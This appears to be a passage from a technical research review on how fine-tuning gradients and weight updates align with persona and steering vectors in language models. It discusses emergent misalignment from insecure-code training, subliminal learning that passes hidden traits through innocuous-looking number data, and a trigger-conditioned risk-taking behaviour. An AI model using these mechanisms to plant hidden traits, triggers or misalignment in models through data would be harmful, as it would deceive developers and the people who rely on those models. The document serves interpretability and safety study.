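Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.0122 at a single token could easily be chance. But the measured 0.0122 is an average over many tokens. If the 200 responses have 100 tokens each, it averages 20,000 cosines. If these were independent and each varied by 0.017 around zero, their average would have a standard error of 0.017/√20,000, or about 0.00012. The measured value would then be about a hundred standard errors from zero.

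The cosines aren't independent, though, because gradients at different tokens have directions in common. If a random vector happens to overlap slightly with a common direction, it does so at every token, and averaging doesn't remove the overlap. If all the gradients pointed the same way, the average cosine would vary as much across random vectors as a single cosine does, and a value of 0.0122 could again easily be due to chance.

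The right null distribution is therefore the spread of the whole average when it is computed for many other vectors. A near-zero average for one random vector is reassuring, but the SteerCheck results showed that random vectors are a lenient comparison for a mean-difference vector. Persona vectors for other traits are a better comparison.

The order of averaging also greatly affects the cosine. For two traits in Qwen3-4B, Grant and colleagues averaged the gradients first and then took the cosine, which was 0.19 for pirate speech, many times larger than any value in the table. Averaging preserves what the gradients share and cancels much of the rest. If each gradient had length 1, with a component of 0.012 along the persona vector and an otherwise random direction, averaging over 10,000 tokens would keep the 0.012 component and shrink the random part to about 0.01, giving a cosine of 0.77.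 The measured value is much lower, which suggests that the gradients also share other directions unrelated to the trait.

The cosine of the averaged gradient is arguably the more relevant of the two for weight updates. As the previous section showed, the part of an update that acts like a steering vector lies along the average error signal, and long gradients count for more in that average than short ones. But this cosine gives a second exception, hallucination in Qwen3-4B, where it was −0.14 and was negative at all five layers tested, although fine-tuning still taught the model to hallucinate almost every time. The per-token average for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B was positive, but both the model and the statistic differ, so either could explain the change in sign.

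### The overlap as a slope of the loss

The gradient's projection on a persona vector has a simple meaning. Suppose we add εv to the residual stream after one layer, at every token position. The activations h₁, …, h_T that this layer produces don't depend on ε, so the loss on a text becomes

L(ε) = L(h₁ + εv, …, h_T + εv)

By the chain rule, its slope is

dL/dε = Σ_t ∇_{h_t}L · v

where each gradient already includes every route by which position t affects the predictions at later positions. The slope of the loss with respect to steering strength is the sum of the activation gradient's projections on the steering vector. At ε = 0, a negative slope means that the negative gradients point, in sum, along v.

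Whether the first gradient points along a persona vector is therefore almost the same question as whether a little steering with that vector would make the training texts more probable. The positive value for evil is unsurprising, because the vector makes the model more evil and the texts are evil.

As ε grows, the loss should fall until the summed projection reaches zero and then rise, and Grant and colleagues observed this pattern. Of the strengths they tried on the evil texts, 0.75 gave the lowest loss, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. At a strength of 2, the loss was 3.97 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), above the 3.70 without steering. The average cosine there was −0.021, meaning that the gradient pointed against the vector, because the vector added more "evil" than fit the texts.

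They repeated the test on 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt. The summed projection always changed sign within 0.06 of the strength where the loss was lowest, as the identity requires. The average cosine changed sign up to 0.41 away from that strength, because it weights tokens equally regardless of the size of their gradients and leaves out the prompt tokens. In 42 of the 44 cases, it changed sign at a strength closer to zero than the one with the lowest loss. An average cosine as small as sycophancy's −0.0013 is therefore compatible with a loss that still falls slightly with steering toward sycophancy.

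The same experiment also tested the sycophancy vector on the evil texts. The loss was lowest at a negative strength, so the gradient pointed away from sycophancy while it pointed toward evil. So not every persona vector would overlap with the gradient as the evil vector does. But the loss on ordinary, harmless answers was also lowest at a negative strength of the sycophancy vector, so the push away from sycophancy has little to do with evil. That push might explain why sycophantic data give a value near zero, if the vector makes text in general less predictable and this cancels the benefit from the trait.

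The overlap is small even though the texts are blatantly evil, probably in part because the model predicts each token during training from the true preceding ones. A few words into a malicious answer, a malicious continuation is already likely, so the error no longer has much to do with evil. Spanish may be an extreme case, since the first words of a Spanish answer almost determine the language of the rest.

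The overlap also disappears as the model learns. In an ordinary fine-tuning run on the evil texts, the average cosine fell from 0.0122 at the start to −0.0041 at the end. The cosine measures how much of the trait the model still has to learn, so a value near zero can mean either that the data don't contain the trait or that the model already has it.

### From the gradient to the step

Training can only produce the activation changes that a weight update allows, and Grant and colleagues work these out to first order for plain gradient descent. If J_t is the matrix of derivatives of h_t with respect to all the weights up to that layer, then

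Δh_t ≈ −η Σ_s J_t J_sᵀ ∇_{h_s}L

The sum runs over all positions s, so errors at other tokens also change the activation at token t. For a single writer matrix, J_t J_sᵀ equals the scalar a_t·a_s times the identity matrix, which gives the weighted sum of error signals from the previous section. For weights in earlier layers, J_t J_sᵀ is usually not a multiple of the identity, so it turns the gradient toward directions that those weights can change easily.

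To see how much this matters, they took one gradient step on each of 100 evil texts, updating all the weights of the original model. The actual change in activations had a positive cosine with the negative gradient, but the two were clearly different. The change had a positive cosine with the evil vector only in the later layers, so a full-parameter step preserves the gradient's overlap with that vector in only part of the network.

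### A test in weight space

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tests directly whether the first weight update makes misaligned answers more likely, without using the persona vector in this measurement. The model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the training data are the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used to produce emergent misalignment. The test has four steps.

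1. Collect 195 test items, each with a prompt unrelated to the training data, a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. Models already fine-tuned into misalignment wrote both answers, so that a difference in writing style between models doesn't separate them.
2. Define the misalignment margin of an item as the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. In the original model it averages −79 nats, a strong preference for the aligned answers.
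3. Compute the weight gradient on 64 training examples and keep only the signs of its entries, reversed. This is the first step of the Adam optimizer, which at the start of training divides each entry by its own size and so moves every weight by the same amount, up or down.
4. Take the inner product of this step with the gradient of the margin. A positive result means that the step raises the margin, to first order.

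This test compares only two weight directions. Nadaf also extracts a persona subspace from the model's activations, but doesn't measure its overlap with the first step. The test therefore shows a link between training and misaligned answers, but not whether the persona subspace mediates it. The step is also a full fine-tuning step, covering about ten billion weights, whereas Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs use LoRA, whose first step is different.

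For insecure code, the cosine between the step and the margin gradient was 0.0192. With ten billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.00001, so the measured value is about 2,000 times this simplest chance baseline.

Error bars over test items aren't a sufficient null, as Nadaf's random control vector shows. Its cosines with the items' margin gradients averaged 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ across items. If we treated the 195 items as independent, the standard error would be 6 × 10⁻⁷, and the random vector would be almost five standard errors from zero. This can happen with any random vector because the margin gradients of different items have much in common, so a vector that overlaps slightly with one tends to overlap with the others. The real effect here is thousands of times larger, so the problem doesn't affect the result, but it would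 be serious for smaller effects.

For a sharper comparison, Nadaf used the educational version of the data, in which the user asks for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Betley and colleagues had found that training on this version mostly doesn't cause broad misalignment. Because the code is identical, any difference between the first training steps on the two versions must come from the requests.

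The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version, which pairs the same code with an innocent request, in 69% of 75 prompt clusters. In a permutation test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 1 in 10,000, the lowest value the test could return. But the difference in cosine averaged only 0.0014, about 7% of the level that both versions reached. The results for the two versions had a correlation of 0.99 across clusters, so the first step had nearly the same effect on the margin with either version.

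### Harmless data have a larger overlap

The remaining controls make the common level harder to interpret. Harmless chat had a cosine of 0.0233, above the 0.0192 for insecure code. Insecure code with answers scrambled so they no longer matched the requests had a cosine of 0.0316. The table adds the other comparisons. Its values differ slightly because they are averaged over the 195 single items instead of the clusters.

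| Direction compared with the margin gradient | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| First step on the misaligned test answers themselves | 0.0734 |
| First step on scrambled insecure code | 0.0317 |
| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on educational insecure code | 0.0179 |
| Complete updates of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
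| Random signs | 0.000003 |

The top row shows that the method can detect a direct push toward misaligned answers. The next rows show that a cosine near 0.02 does not indicate such a push. A developer who flagged every data set whose first training step raises the margin would flag ordinary chat before insecure code.

Nadaf doesn't know what makes up the common level. In a related set of fine-tuning runs, Nadaf tracked the two kinds of answer separately and found that the aligned answers became more likely. This counts against the guess that any training makes the aligned answers less likely because they resemble the model's usual style.

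The algebra of writer matrices suggests at least why weight gradients from unrelated texts can overlap. For two tokens with error signals δ and δ′ and inputs a and a′, the gradients are δaᵀ and δ′a′ᵀ, and the cosine between them is

cos(δ, δ′) × cos(a, a′)

If the inputs to writer matrices share a large common component, as activations do, the second factor is close to 1 for almost any pair of texts, and a weak common tendency in the error signals is enough to make the cosine positive everywhere. That tendency could be as simple as a push toward a different answer length or format. This is only a rough guide to Nadaf's numbers, because Adam takes signs of a sum over many tokens.

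The same objection applies to gradient cosines against persona vectors. A cosine of 0.0122 on evil data would mean much less if harmless answers to the same questions gave 0.010. Comparing the gradient from one data set with several persona vectors shows which trait it overlaps with most. Showing that the overlap comes from the harmful content requires comparing gradients from several data sets with the same vector.

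The insecure and educational versions meet this requirement, which makes the small difference between them the most informative of Nadaf's results. But that difference did not carry over into behavior. After fine-tuning, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 1.8–5.2% of the test questions, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This is, if anything, the reverse of the order expected from the first step. The first-step reading does predict fairly well which prompts will have the largest change in margin.

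### Do insecure and educational code push in opposite directions?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the same two kinds of data and reached a much stronger conclusion. For 400 examples of each, Giordani computed the gradient with respect to the last layer's attention output matrix in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a matrix with about 26 million entries. Gradients from the same data set often had positive cosines, while gradients from different data sets were often perpendicular or had negative cosines. Giordani takes this to mean that the two data sets would send training along different and potentially opposing paths.

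But before taking the cosines, Giordani subtracted the average of all 800 gradients from each one, and this step alone makes the two groups look opposed. If the groups have average gradients m₁ and m₂, the overall average is (m₁ + m₂)/2. Subtracting it leaves the groups with averages of (m₁ − m₂)/2 and −(m₁ − m₂)/2, which point in opposite directions whatever the original gradients were. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, and a training step on either would do nearly the same thing. After subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1.

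Training doesn't subtract the average, so the negative cosines are not evidence of opposing paths. Nadaf's measurements, which come from a different model, fit a large common part and a small difference much better than they fit opposing paths.

The experiment shows that the request affects the gradient even when the code is the same, because subtracting the average would not have produced two distinct blocks without a consistent difference between the two groups. It is less clear that this difference reflects the user's intent. The educational requests are longer, and many end with a similar note telling the model that the code is intentionally vulnerable and for legitimate purposes only. Repeated wording makes the inputs to the matrix similar within a group, and by the product formula above, this is enough to raise that group's cosines. Giordani also warns that structural differences between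 the data sets could be responsible.

Nadaf's comparison uses the same two kinds of request and so has the same weakness, but a further experiment addresses it. Nadaf added text to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior expected, so that the behavior reveals less about the speaker's character. This lowered the first step's effect on the misalignment margin by slightly more than the difference between insecure and educational code. Scrambled text of the same length lowered it only about a tenth as much, so the prompt's meaning, and not just its length, influences where the first gradient points.

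### Whether a small overlap adds up

If a training step has a cosine of 0.02 with the activation direction, 99.96% of its squared length lies in other directions. Even so small an overlap could matter if it is consistent, because over n steps a constant component grows in proportion to n, while components that vary at random grow only as √n. Nadaf's runs on insecure code lasted 375 steps. If every step had a cosine of 0.02 and was otherwise random, the sum of those steps would have a cosine of about 0.36.

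The complete updates in the table show no such growth. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports are broadly misaligned, yet their updates' cosines with the margin gradient are five to seven times smaller than that of a single step on insecure code. The comparison isn't clean, because the data differ and the updates come from LoRA. Still, a model can become misaligned through a weight change that is almost perpendicular to the direction that initially raises the margin fastest. Either the other components of the gradient are consistent too, or later gradients point in different directions from the early ones. An update with a small cosine at the starting weights can also still raise the margin substantially, because the margin gradient changes as the weights move.

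After ordinary fine-tuning on the evil texts, Qwen2.5-7B's average activation on those texts had moved 5.7 units along the evil vector, from −22.9 to about −17.2. The small overlap at the start of training therefore correctly indicated the direction of the eventual shift. But when Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer throughout a training run, the model became almost exactly as evil as it had with ordinary fine-tuning, so this component was not the main route by which it learned to be evil.

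## How the optimizer and the adapter's rank change the agreement

If fine-tuning on malicious advice moves a model's activations in a different direction from the evil vector, the vector may be a poor description of what the model learns from that advice. The training texts don't define a correct direction to compare against. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* by using a vector to produce the training data, so they know in advance which direction the student should learn.

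### A test with a known answer

Their experiments build on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. A teacher model receives a system prompt that begins "You love cats" and continues lists of random numbers. Filters remove any continuation with a visible link to cats. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining continuations without the system prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and rank-8 LoRA, the student named the cat as its favorite animal in 68% of answers, up from 2% before training.

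Blank and colleagues compare two directions in the residual stream, both measured at the marker that opens the assistant's turn:

- The teacher vector is the average change that the cat prompt causes in the original model's activations on the number prompts.
- The student vector is the shift that fine-tuning induces on the same prompts, with a neutral system prompt both before and after training.

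They computed the cosine between the two at checkpoints during training and averaged it over all layers. It rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps for every trait. For a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1. This is still six times the typical cosine of random directions in 3,584 dimensions, so even harmless training on number lists moves the activations slightly toward these vectors.

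The overlap arises partly because the teacher vectors for different traits all come from number prompts and share a component. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over traits from the teacher vectors, and did the same for the student vectors. Teacher and student vectors for the same trait still had high cosines, while mismatched pairs were typically near zero. Subtracting an average made Giordani's two groups of gradients look opposed, but it can't produce this result, because a student shift without trait-specific information would match its own teacher no better than the others.

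Adding the student vector to the original model also made that model prefer cats far more often. Resetting the student's component along this vector to the original model's value removed more than half of the student's preference for cats, but not all of it, so part of what the student learned lies outside this direction.

A prompted teacher only approximates a steered one, so a stricter version of the experiment replaces the prompt with a vector added to the teacher's residual stream at a single layer. Some vectors represented traits such as pirate speech or happiness, and others were random. The student trained on number lists as before. With LoRA, the cosine between the student's induced shift and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 for every vector within 1,000 steps. With full fine-tuning, it exceeded 0.3 for every trait.

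A cosine of 0.5 means a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the one correct direction, and 0.3 means 9%. Both cosines are far above the control, but they leave most of the shift unexplained even in this favorable case. The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs were also not closely matched, since LoRA used ten times the learning rate and ran for ten epochs instead of three.

The students learned random vectors as reliably as meaningful ones, but they took on a trait only if steering with its vector could also produce it. Geometric agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a visible change in behavior.

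### Why agreement can grow during training

A small calculation shows why steered data should teach the vector, and why the first gradient may hardly show it. Suppose the teacher adds a small vector v at every token after one layer, and the student can add any constant vector u at the same place. The student's expected loss on the teacher's text is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, which is the case at u = v. The excess loss is approximately

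½ (v − u)ᵀF(v − u)

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the model's predictions react to a small shift in each direction. At the start u is zero, so the negative gradient is Fv. Its dot product with v is vᵀFv, which is never negative, because F has no negative eigenvalues. To this approximation, the first gradient on steered data can't point away from the vector. It can still point mostly elsewhere if the predictions are much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

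Let v = (1, 0.1), and let the loss be 100 times as sensitive to the second coordinate as to the first. The negative gradient at u = (0, 0) is (1, 10), whose cosine with v is 0.20. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent takes u from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.1). The second coordinate now matches v's, so only the first keeps growing. The cosine between u and v is 0.76 after 10 steps and above 0.99 after 100.

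Blank and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the original model, the gradient on the cat teacher's numbers differed from the gradient on ordinary numbers by a small but consistent component along the teacher vector. Adding half the teacher vector at one token position in every layer lowered the loss on the cat teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. Giving the model the cat prompt lowered it to 0.586, so the vector produced about a third of the prompt's improvement.

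The guarantee holds only if the vector generated the data. If the evil texts came from another source, the lowest-loss solution may lie far from any evil vector, and then there is no reason to expect agreement to grow.

### Plain gradient descent and Adam

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights. When Blank and colleagues trained students on the cat teacher's numbers with SGD, the students did not come to prefer cats, even with a learning rate chosen to match Adam's final loss. They attribute the failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters with very large gradients.

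Suppose one parameter has a gradient of 10 and thousands of others have gradients of 0.01. An SGD step that moves the first by 0.001 moves each of the others by only 0.000001. If the weak, consistent signal for the vector is spread over the others, SGD barely learns it, and raising the learning rate to compensate may make the first parameter overshoot. Adam avoids this by scaling each gradient so that all the parameters move by similar amounts.

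To test this explanation, they froze at zero the tenth of the parameters with the largest gradients and gave the rest the same fixed step size. The student then learned to prefer cats without Adam, so limiting the outliers mattered, rather than adapting each weight's step individually.

Adam also changes the direction of the shift, because its first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For a single token, it moves a writer matrix's output along −sign(δ) instead of −δ. In the example above, this replaces (1, 10) with (1, 1) and raises the cosine with the correct vector from 0.20 to 0.77. Adam would do worse than SGD if the correct vector were concentrated in the few coordinates with large gradients.

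Other groups did transmit traits with SGD. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a concurrent paper whose result Blank and colleagues could not reproduce. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), where the teacher carries a trained steering vector, SGD transmitted the trait after enough searching over training settings. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's activations generally moved the student's activations in the opposite direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got transfer with SGD in Pythia-160M, a small model without chat training, under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam.

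An experiment by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explains much of the conflict. They trained rank-8 students for 4,500 steps on numbers generated by a teacher that prefers cats. With SGD, at a learning rate 15,000 times Adam's, students acquired the preference from 100,000 different examples but not from 10,000 examples repeated 30 times. With Adam, they acquired it even from the repeated examples. Blank and colleagues' students also saw 10,000 examples, the number with which SGD failed in this experiment.

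The number of different examples could matter because gradient components specific to single examples largely cancel when the examples are fresh, but recur in every pass when they are repeated. The student can therefore learn the teacher's direction without Adam, but with Adam it needs less data and less tuning.

### Adapter rank

Nief and colleagues found that a higher rank doesn't always help a student find the right direction, even though a rank-64 adapter can do everything a rank-8 adapter can. Transfer first rises and then falls with rank, and it vanishes under full fine-tuning. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

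Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to using one learning rate for all ranks, which was too low for the smallest adapters. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell almost steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. With 500,000 examples, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning, so LoRA, like Adam, isn't necessary for transfer.

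Feng and colleagues argue that restrictions on training favor simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of number lists. Penalizing the size of the update had the same effect as using a low rank. A rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 examples barely learned the preference without a penalty, but showed it in 71–79% of answers with a tuned one.

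To find where the preference resides in the weights, they also kept only the largest singular directions of each matrix's update, which are the rank-1 pieces that contribute most to it. In low-rank students, one or two directions per matrix carried nearly all of the preference. By contrast, a student fully fine-tuned on a million examples from an owl-loving teacher named the owl in 86% of answers, but the eight largest directions held only 3% of the update's squared length. On their own, they produced the preference in 19% of answers. Scaling them up to the length of the whole update brought the rate back to 86%.

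The preference thus came from a compact part of the full fine-tuning update, which also contained much larger changes. Comparing the whole update with a reference direction in weight space could therefore give a low cosine even if the relevant part agrees well. This evidence comes from one training run and concerns only behavior, since Feng and colleagues did not compare the retained directions with a teacher vector.

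The effect of rank also depends on how the teacher got its trait. When Feng and colleagues gave the teacher a trained steering vector instead of a prompt, transfer was about equal from rank 1 to rank 256. Full fine-tuning also worked with only 10,000 examples, although less well for two of the three animals. A signal from a single vector may be easy enough to learn without a restriction on rank.

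Even strong agreement may apply only to some inputs. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-8 student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. Under this prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favorite animal contained "wolf". Under Qwen's usual prompt, 0.9% did, below the original model's 8.9%. In students trained with the usual prompt, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. An induced shift measured under one system prompt may therefore be largely absent under another.

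### LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a harder test because no known vector generates insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on the 6,000 insecure-code examples of Betley and colleagues, using LoRA for some runs and full fine-tuning for others. Both kinds of run used the same starting weights, data, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. For each run, they also trained a control on secure code written for the same requests.

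Their persona direction is the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones, taken in layers 49–53. They compared it with the fine-tuned model's drift, the shift that fine-tuning causes on a fixed set of answers. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned model, with one training run per row.

| Training on insecure code | Cosine of drift with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
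|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.1% |

In four further runs per method, rank-32 LoRA averaged 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning averaged 0.3%. The difference remained when both methods used the same training program and learning rate (3.5% against 0.1%). The LoRA result varied between runs, and one of the five rank-32 runs produced no more misalignment than its secure-code control.

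Every rank-64 adapter also reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of training together. The trend didn't appear in the 7B and 14B models, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Full fine-tuning gave a negative cosine with both insecure and secure code, averaging −0.073 and −0.065 over four runs. The security flaws therefore had almost nothing to do with the sign, and the negative cosine does not mean that full fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model less misaligned. The content did matter for LoRA. In the run where insecure code gave a cosine of +0.11, the secure-code control gave zero.

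The sign of the cosine also depends on the texts used to measure drift. Drake and Eberstadt first measured drift on the same answers they used to compute the persona direction. They then repeated the measurement on 200 answers that the original instruction-tuned model had given to unrelated questions. All the LoRA cosines for the instruction-tuned model became negative, between −0.03 and −0.08, and the cosine for full fine-tuning fell to −0.21. The methods stayed in the same order, and insecure code still gave higher values than secure code.

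Every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model, with either kind of code, moved its activations toward those of the base model. The cosines between these shifts and the direction from the base to the instruction-tuned model were about −0.75 to −0.80. If this common shift overlaps slightly with the persona direction on some texts, it lowers every cosine with the persona direction on those texts. How a cosine differs from the matched control's is therefore more informative than its sign.

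### The same comparison in the weights

Drake and Eberstadt also looked for the persona direction p, a unit vector, in the updates to the writer matrices. They computed

‖pᵀΔW‖² / (‖ΔW‖² / d)

where d is 5,120, the width of the residual stream. The numerator is the part of the update that writes along p. The denominator is what a random direction would get on average, so a value of 1 means chance. For the instruction-tuned model, LoRA gave 3.7 on insecure code and 1.7 on secure code, while full fine-tuning gave 1.4 and 1.5.

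LoRA on insecure code writes more than twice as much along the persona direction as its control does. The amount is still small, at 3.7 times chance, or 0.07% of the update's squared length. It can nevertheless be visible in the average activations, where much of the rest of the update may cancel out.

The result depends on where the persona direction comes from. Drake and Eberstadt took theirs from misaligned models they had trained with LoRA, which could favor LoRA in the comparison. They also built a persona vector from the original instruction-tuned model using Chen and colleagues' recipe, without any data from misaligned fine-tunes. Its cosine with their first direction was between 0.35 and 0.55. They had predicted that the LoRA updates would be equally concentrated along this vector, but every concentration value was between 1.0 and 1.5. Adding the vector to activations still causes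 misaligned answers. An activation direction can therefore steer toward a behavior even when the weight updates that produced the behavior hardly write along it.

### Capacity and distance

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference between the methods to capacity, meaning how freely a method can change the weights, and to how far the task is from broad misalignment. Insecure code is far from it because the examples don't state a harmful intent. Full fine-tuning has the capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing such code. A low-rank adapter doesn't, so it strengthens an existing persona that makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Harmful medical advice is closer to broad misalignment, so training on it produces broad misalignment with either method.

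The medical data support this account. Full fine-tuning on them made about 22% of answers misaligned, while LoRA made 25–28% misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted the LoRA result before measuring it. They also found that steering the original model toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code more than on secure code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope of this loss was almost zero (−0.004, compared with −0.52 before fine-tuning). They take this to mean that the persona had become unnecessary.

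This fully fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers, and no checkpoint during its training exceeded 0.75%. Its near-zero slope therefore doesn't mean that it had already taken on the persona, as the model had in the case of the evil vector after ordinary fine-tuning. The size of the weight change alone doesn't explain the result either. A penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values eventually prevented the model from learning to write insecure code, but misalignment never rose above about 1%.

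The largest singular directions of the fully fine-tuned update don't reveal a hidden persona either. With only the first direction of each matrix kept, the drift had a cosine of −0.12 with the persona direction, about the same as with the whole update. In Feng and colleagues' owl student, the leading directions did carry the trait. But that student was trained on a million examples and the insecure-code models on only 6,000, so more data might change the result here too.

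Distance is the less well-supported half of the explanation. Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely differs between medical advice and code, and they rely on the loss slopes instead. Training on insecure code also misaligns GPT-4o. That training may be full fine-tuning, but OpenAI hasn't published the method. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Their explanation also doesn't imply that removing the persona direction during training always helps, and in their own tests the effect depended on the data.

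### From the first step to the finished update

For insecure code, we may learn little about the final weights even from a correct reading of the first gradient. Nadaf's training runs suggest one reason why the three finished updates' cosines with the margin gradient were five to seven times smaller than a first step's. The first step's predictions for single prompts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual changes in margin, and the actual change per unit of predicted change was nearly the same after 20 steps as after 375.

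This part of the change was therefore complete after about 5% of training. If the weights keep moving while their component toward the margin stays fixed, the cosine must fall. With steps of equal length, the cosine would fall by a factor of about 4 between steps 20 and 375 if the steps were perpendicular to each other, and by about 19 if they all pointed the same way. The observed gap lies within this range, although it compares different data and training methods. With Blank and colleagues' steered teachers, agreement grew because the student was still learning the same vector in later steps.

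Later training can reverse an early gradient's effect on behavior. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers from either a teacher model that preferred owls or an ordinary one, then trained both on the same data without the owl signal. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, which still contained a trace of the owl data when the training data changed. Copying only this average into the other run did not immediately change its weights or outputs, but the difference affected the weights in the next updates.

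Xu then continued training each pair of runs in three ways, two of them designed to have opposite effects. The earlier owl data changed the log-probability of owl answers, relative to a reference answer, by −0.66, +0.01 or +0.66, depending on the continuation. Among 42 ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data, 29 gave a positive effect and 13 a negative one. These continuations lasted only eight updates, so they don't show how often such reversals survive a full training run.

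## Fine-tunes that act like one added vector

Some fine-tunes come close to the simplest case of a weight update, which shifts the activations along the same direction on every input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several of them while studying how a model combines facts scattered across its fine-tuning data to answer questions of a different kind. In one task, they trained a model on the distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked it for the city's real name. In another, the model saw inputs and outputs of a function such as 3x + 2, labeled with a meaningless codename, and then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned to always choose the risky option (or always the safe one), and then had to say whether it was risk-seeking or cautious.

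The experiments used rank-64 LoRA on Gemma 3 12B and trained either all the MLP matrices or only the down-projection of a single layer. The best single-layer adapters did as well as adapters in every layer on the risk task and better on the city and function tasks, probably because they overfit less.

### A rank-64 adapter that writes along one line

For each task, Wang and colleagues took the best layer and recorded what the adapter added to the MLP's output at 40 tokens, half of them from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine with an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter used essentially one direction, although it could have written along 64.

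The absolute cosine ignores both the sign and the size of a shift. An adapter that adds v at one token and −v at the next would pass this test, as would one that adds 5v on training texts and 0.1v elsewhere. The shift from a single gradient step, −ηδ(a·x), varies in the same way, because its sign and size depend on a·x. So the cosines show that the adapter's shifts lie along one line, but not that it adds a constant vector.

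Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the direction, set its length to the adapter's average shift along it, and added the vector to the original model. When added in early layers, the vector came close to the adapter's accuracy on the function 3x + 2, although it varied more between runs and generalized less well overall. A constant vector reproduces much of this adapter's effect. The answer-style adapters that Kunda and colleagues converted into vectors lost far more of their effect, so the result doesn't extend to every fine-tune.

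Some of the extracted vectors have a readable meaning. The logit lens shows which tokens a vector promotes by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and a Chinese word for "reduce", but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo promoted nothing recognizable.

### Trained vectors that work without matching

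Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors without an adapter. They started from a random vector of length 1 and adjusted it to fit the fine-tuning data. In the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the codename, and in the risk task only at the last token before the answer. These vectors generalized at least as well as the adapters.

For a codename, an obvious activation-derived alternative is the average activation on "London" minus the activation on "City 12345". Adding this vector roughly turns the codename's activation into London's, which also works well in early layers. But in the function task, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the activation-derived ones. A trained vector was no more similar to the activation-derived vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in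 random seed, also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other. The evidence here favors the view that these vectors, including those from different seeds, have similar effects but point in different directions.

A fixed vector can also produce behavior that depends on the input. In another task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding one vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that it picks up a signal from any trigger. When they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what a token attends to, the trigger stopped working. Neither the vector nor LoRA helped the model report that it had a trigger.

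### Why many vectors can have one effect

The simplest explanation for how dissimilar vectors can have the same effect is that, to first order, only a vector's component along the gradient g of the behavior score matters. This constrains only one of thousands of dimensions. If two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and are otherwise random, they change the score equally to first order, but the cosine between them is only about 0.09.

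Averaging five such vectors would shrink their random parts and raise the cosine with g from 0.3 to about 0.58. The trained vectors from the five seeds could be averaged in the same way. If their average worked better than any of them at equal length, they would share a useful component despite their low pairwise cosines. Some of the differences between them may also be left over from the random starting vectors, because Wang and colleagues didn't use weight decay, which would have shrunk components that the loss doesn't need. These leftovers can't explain much of the difference if training makes the vectors far longer than 1.

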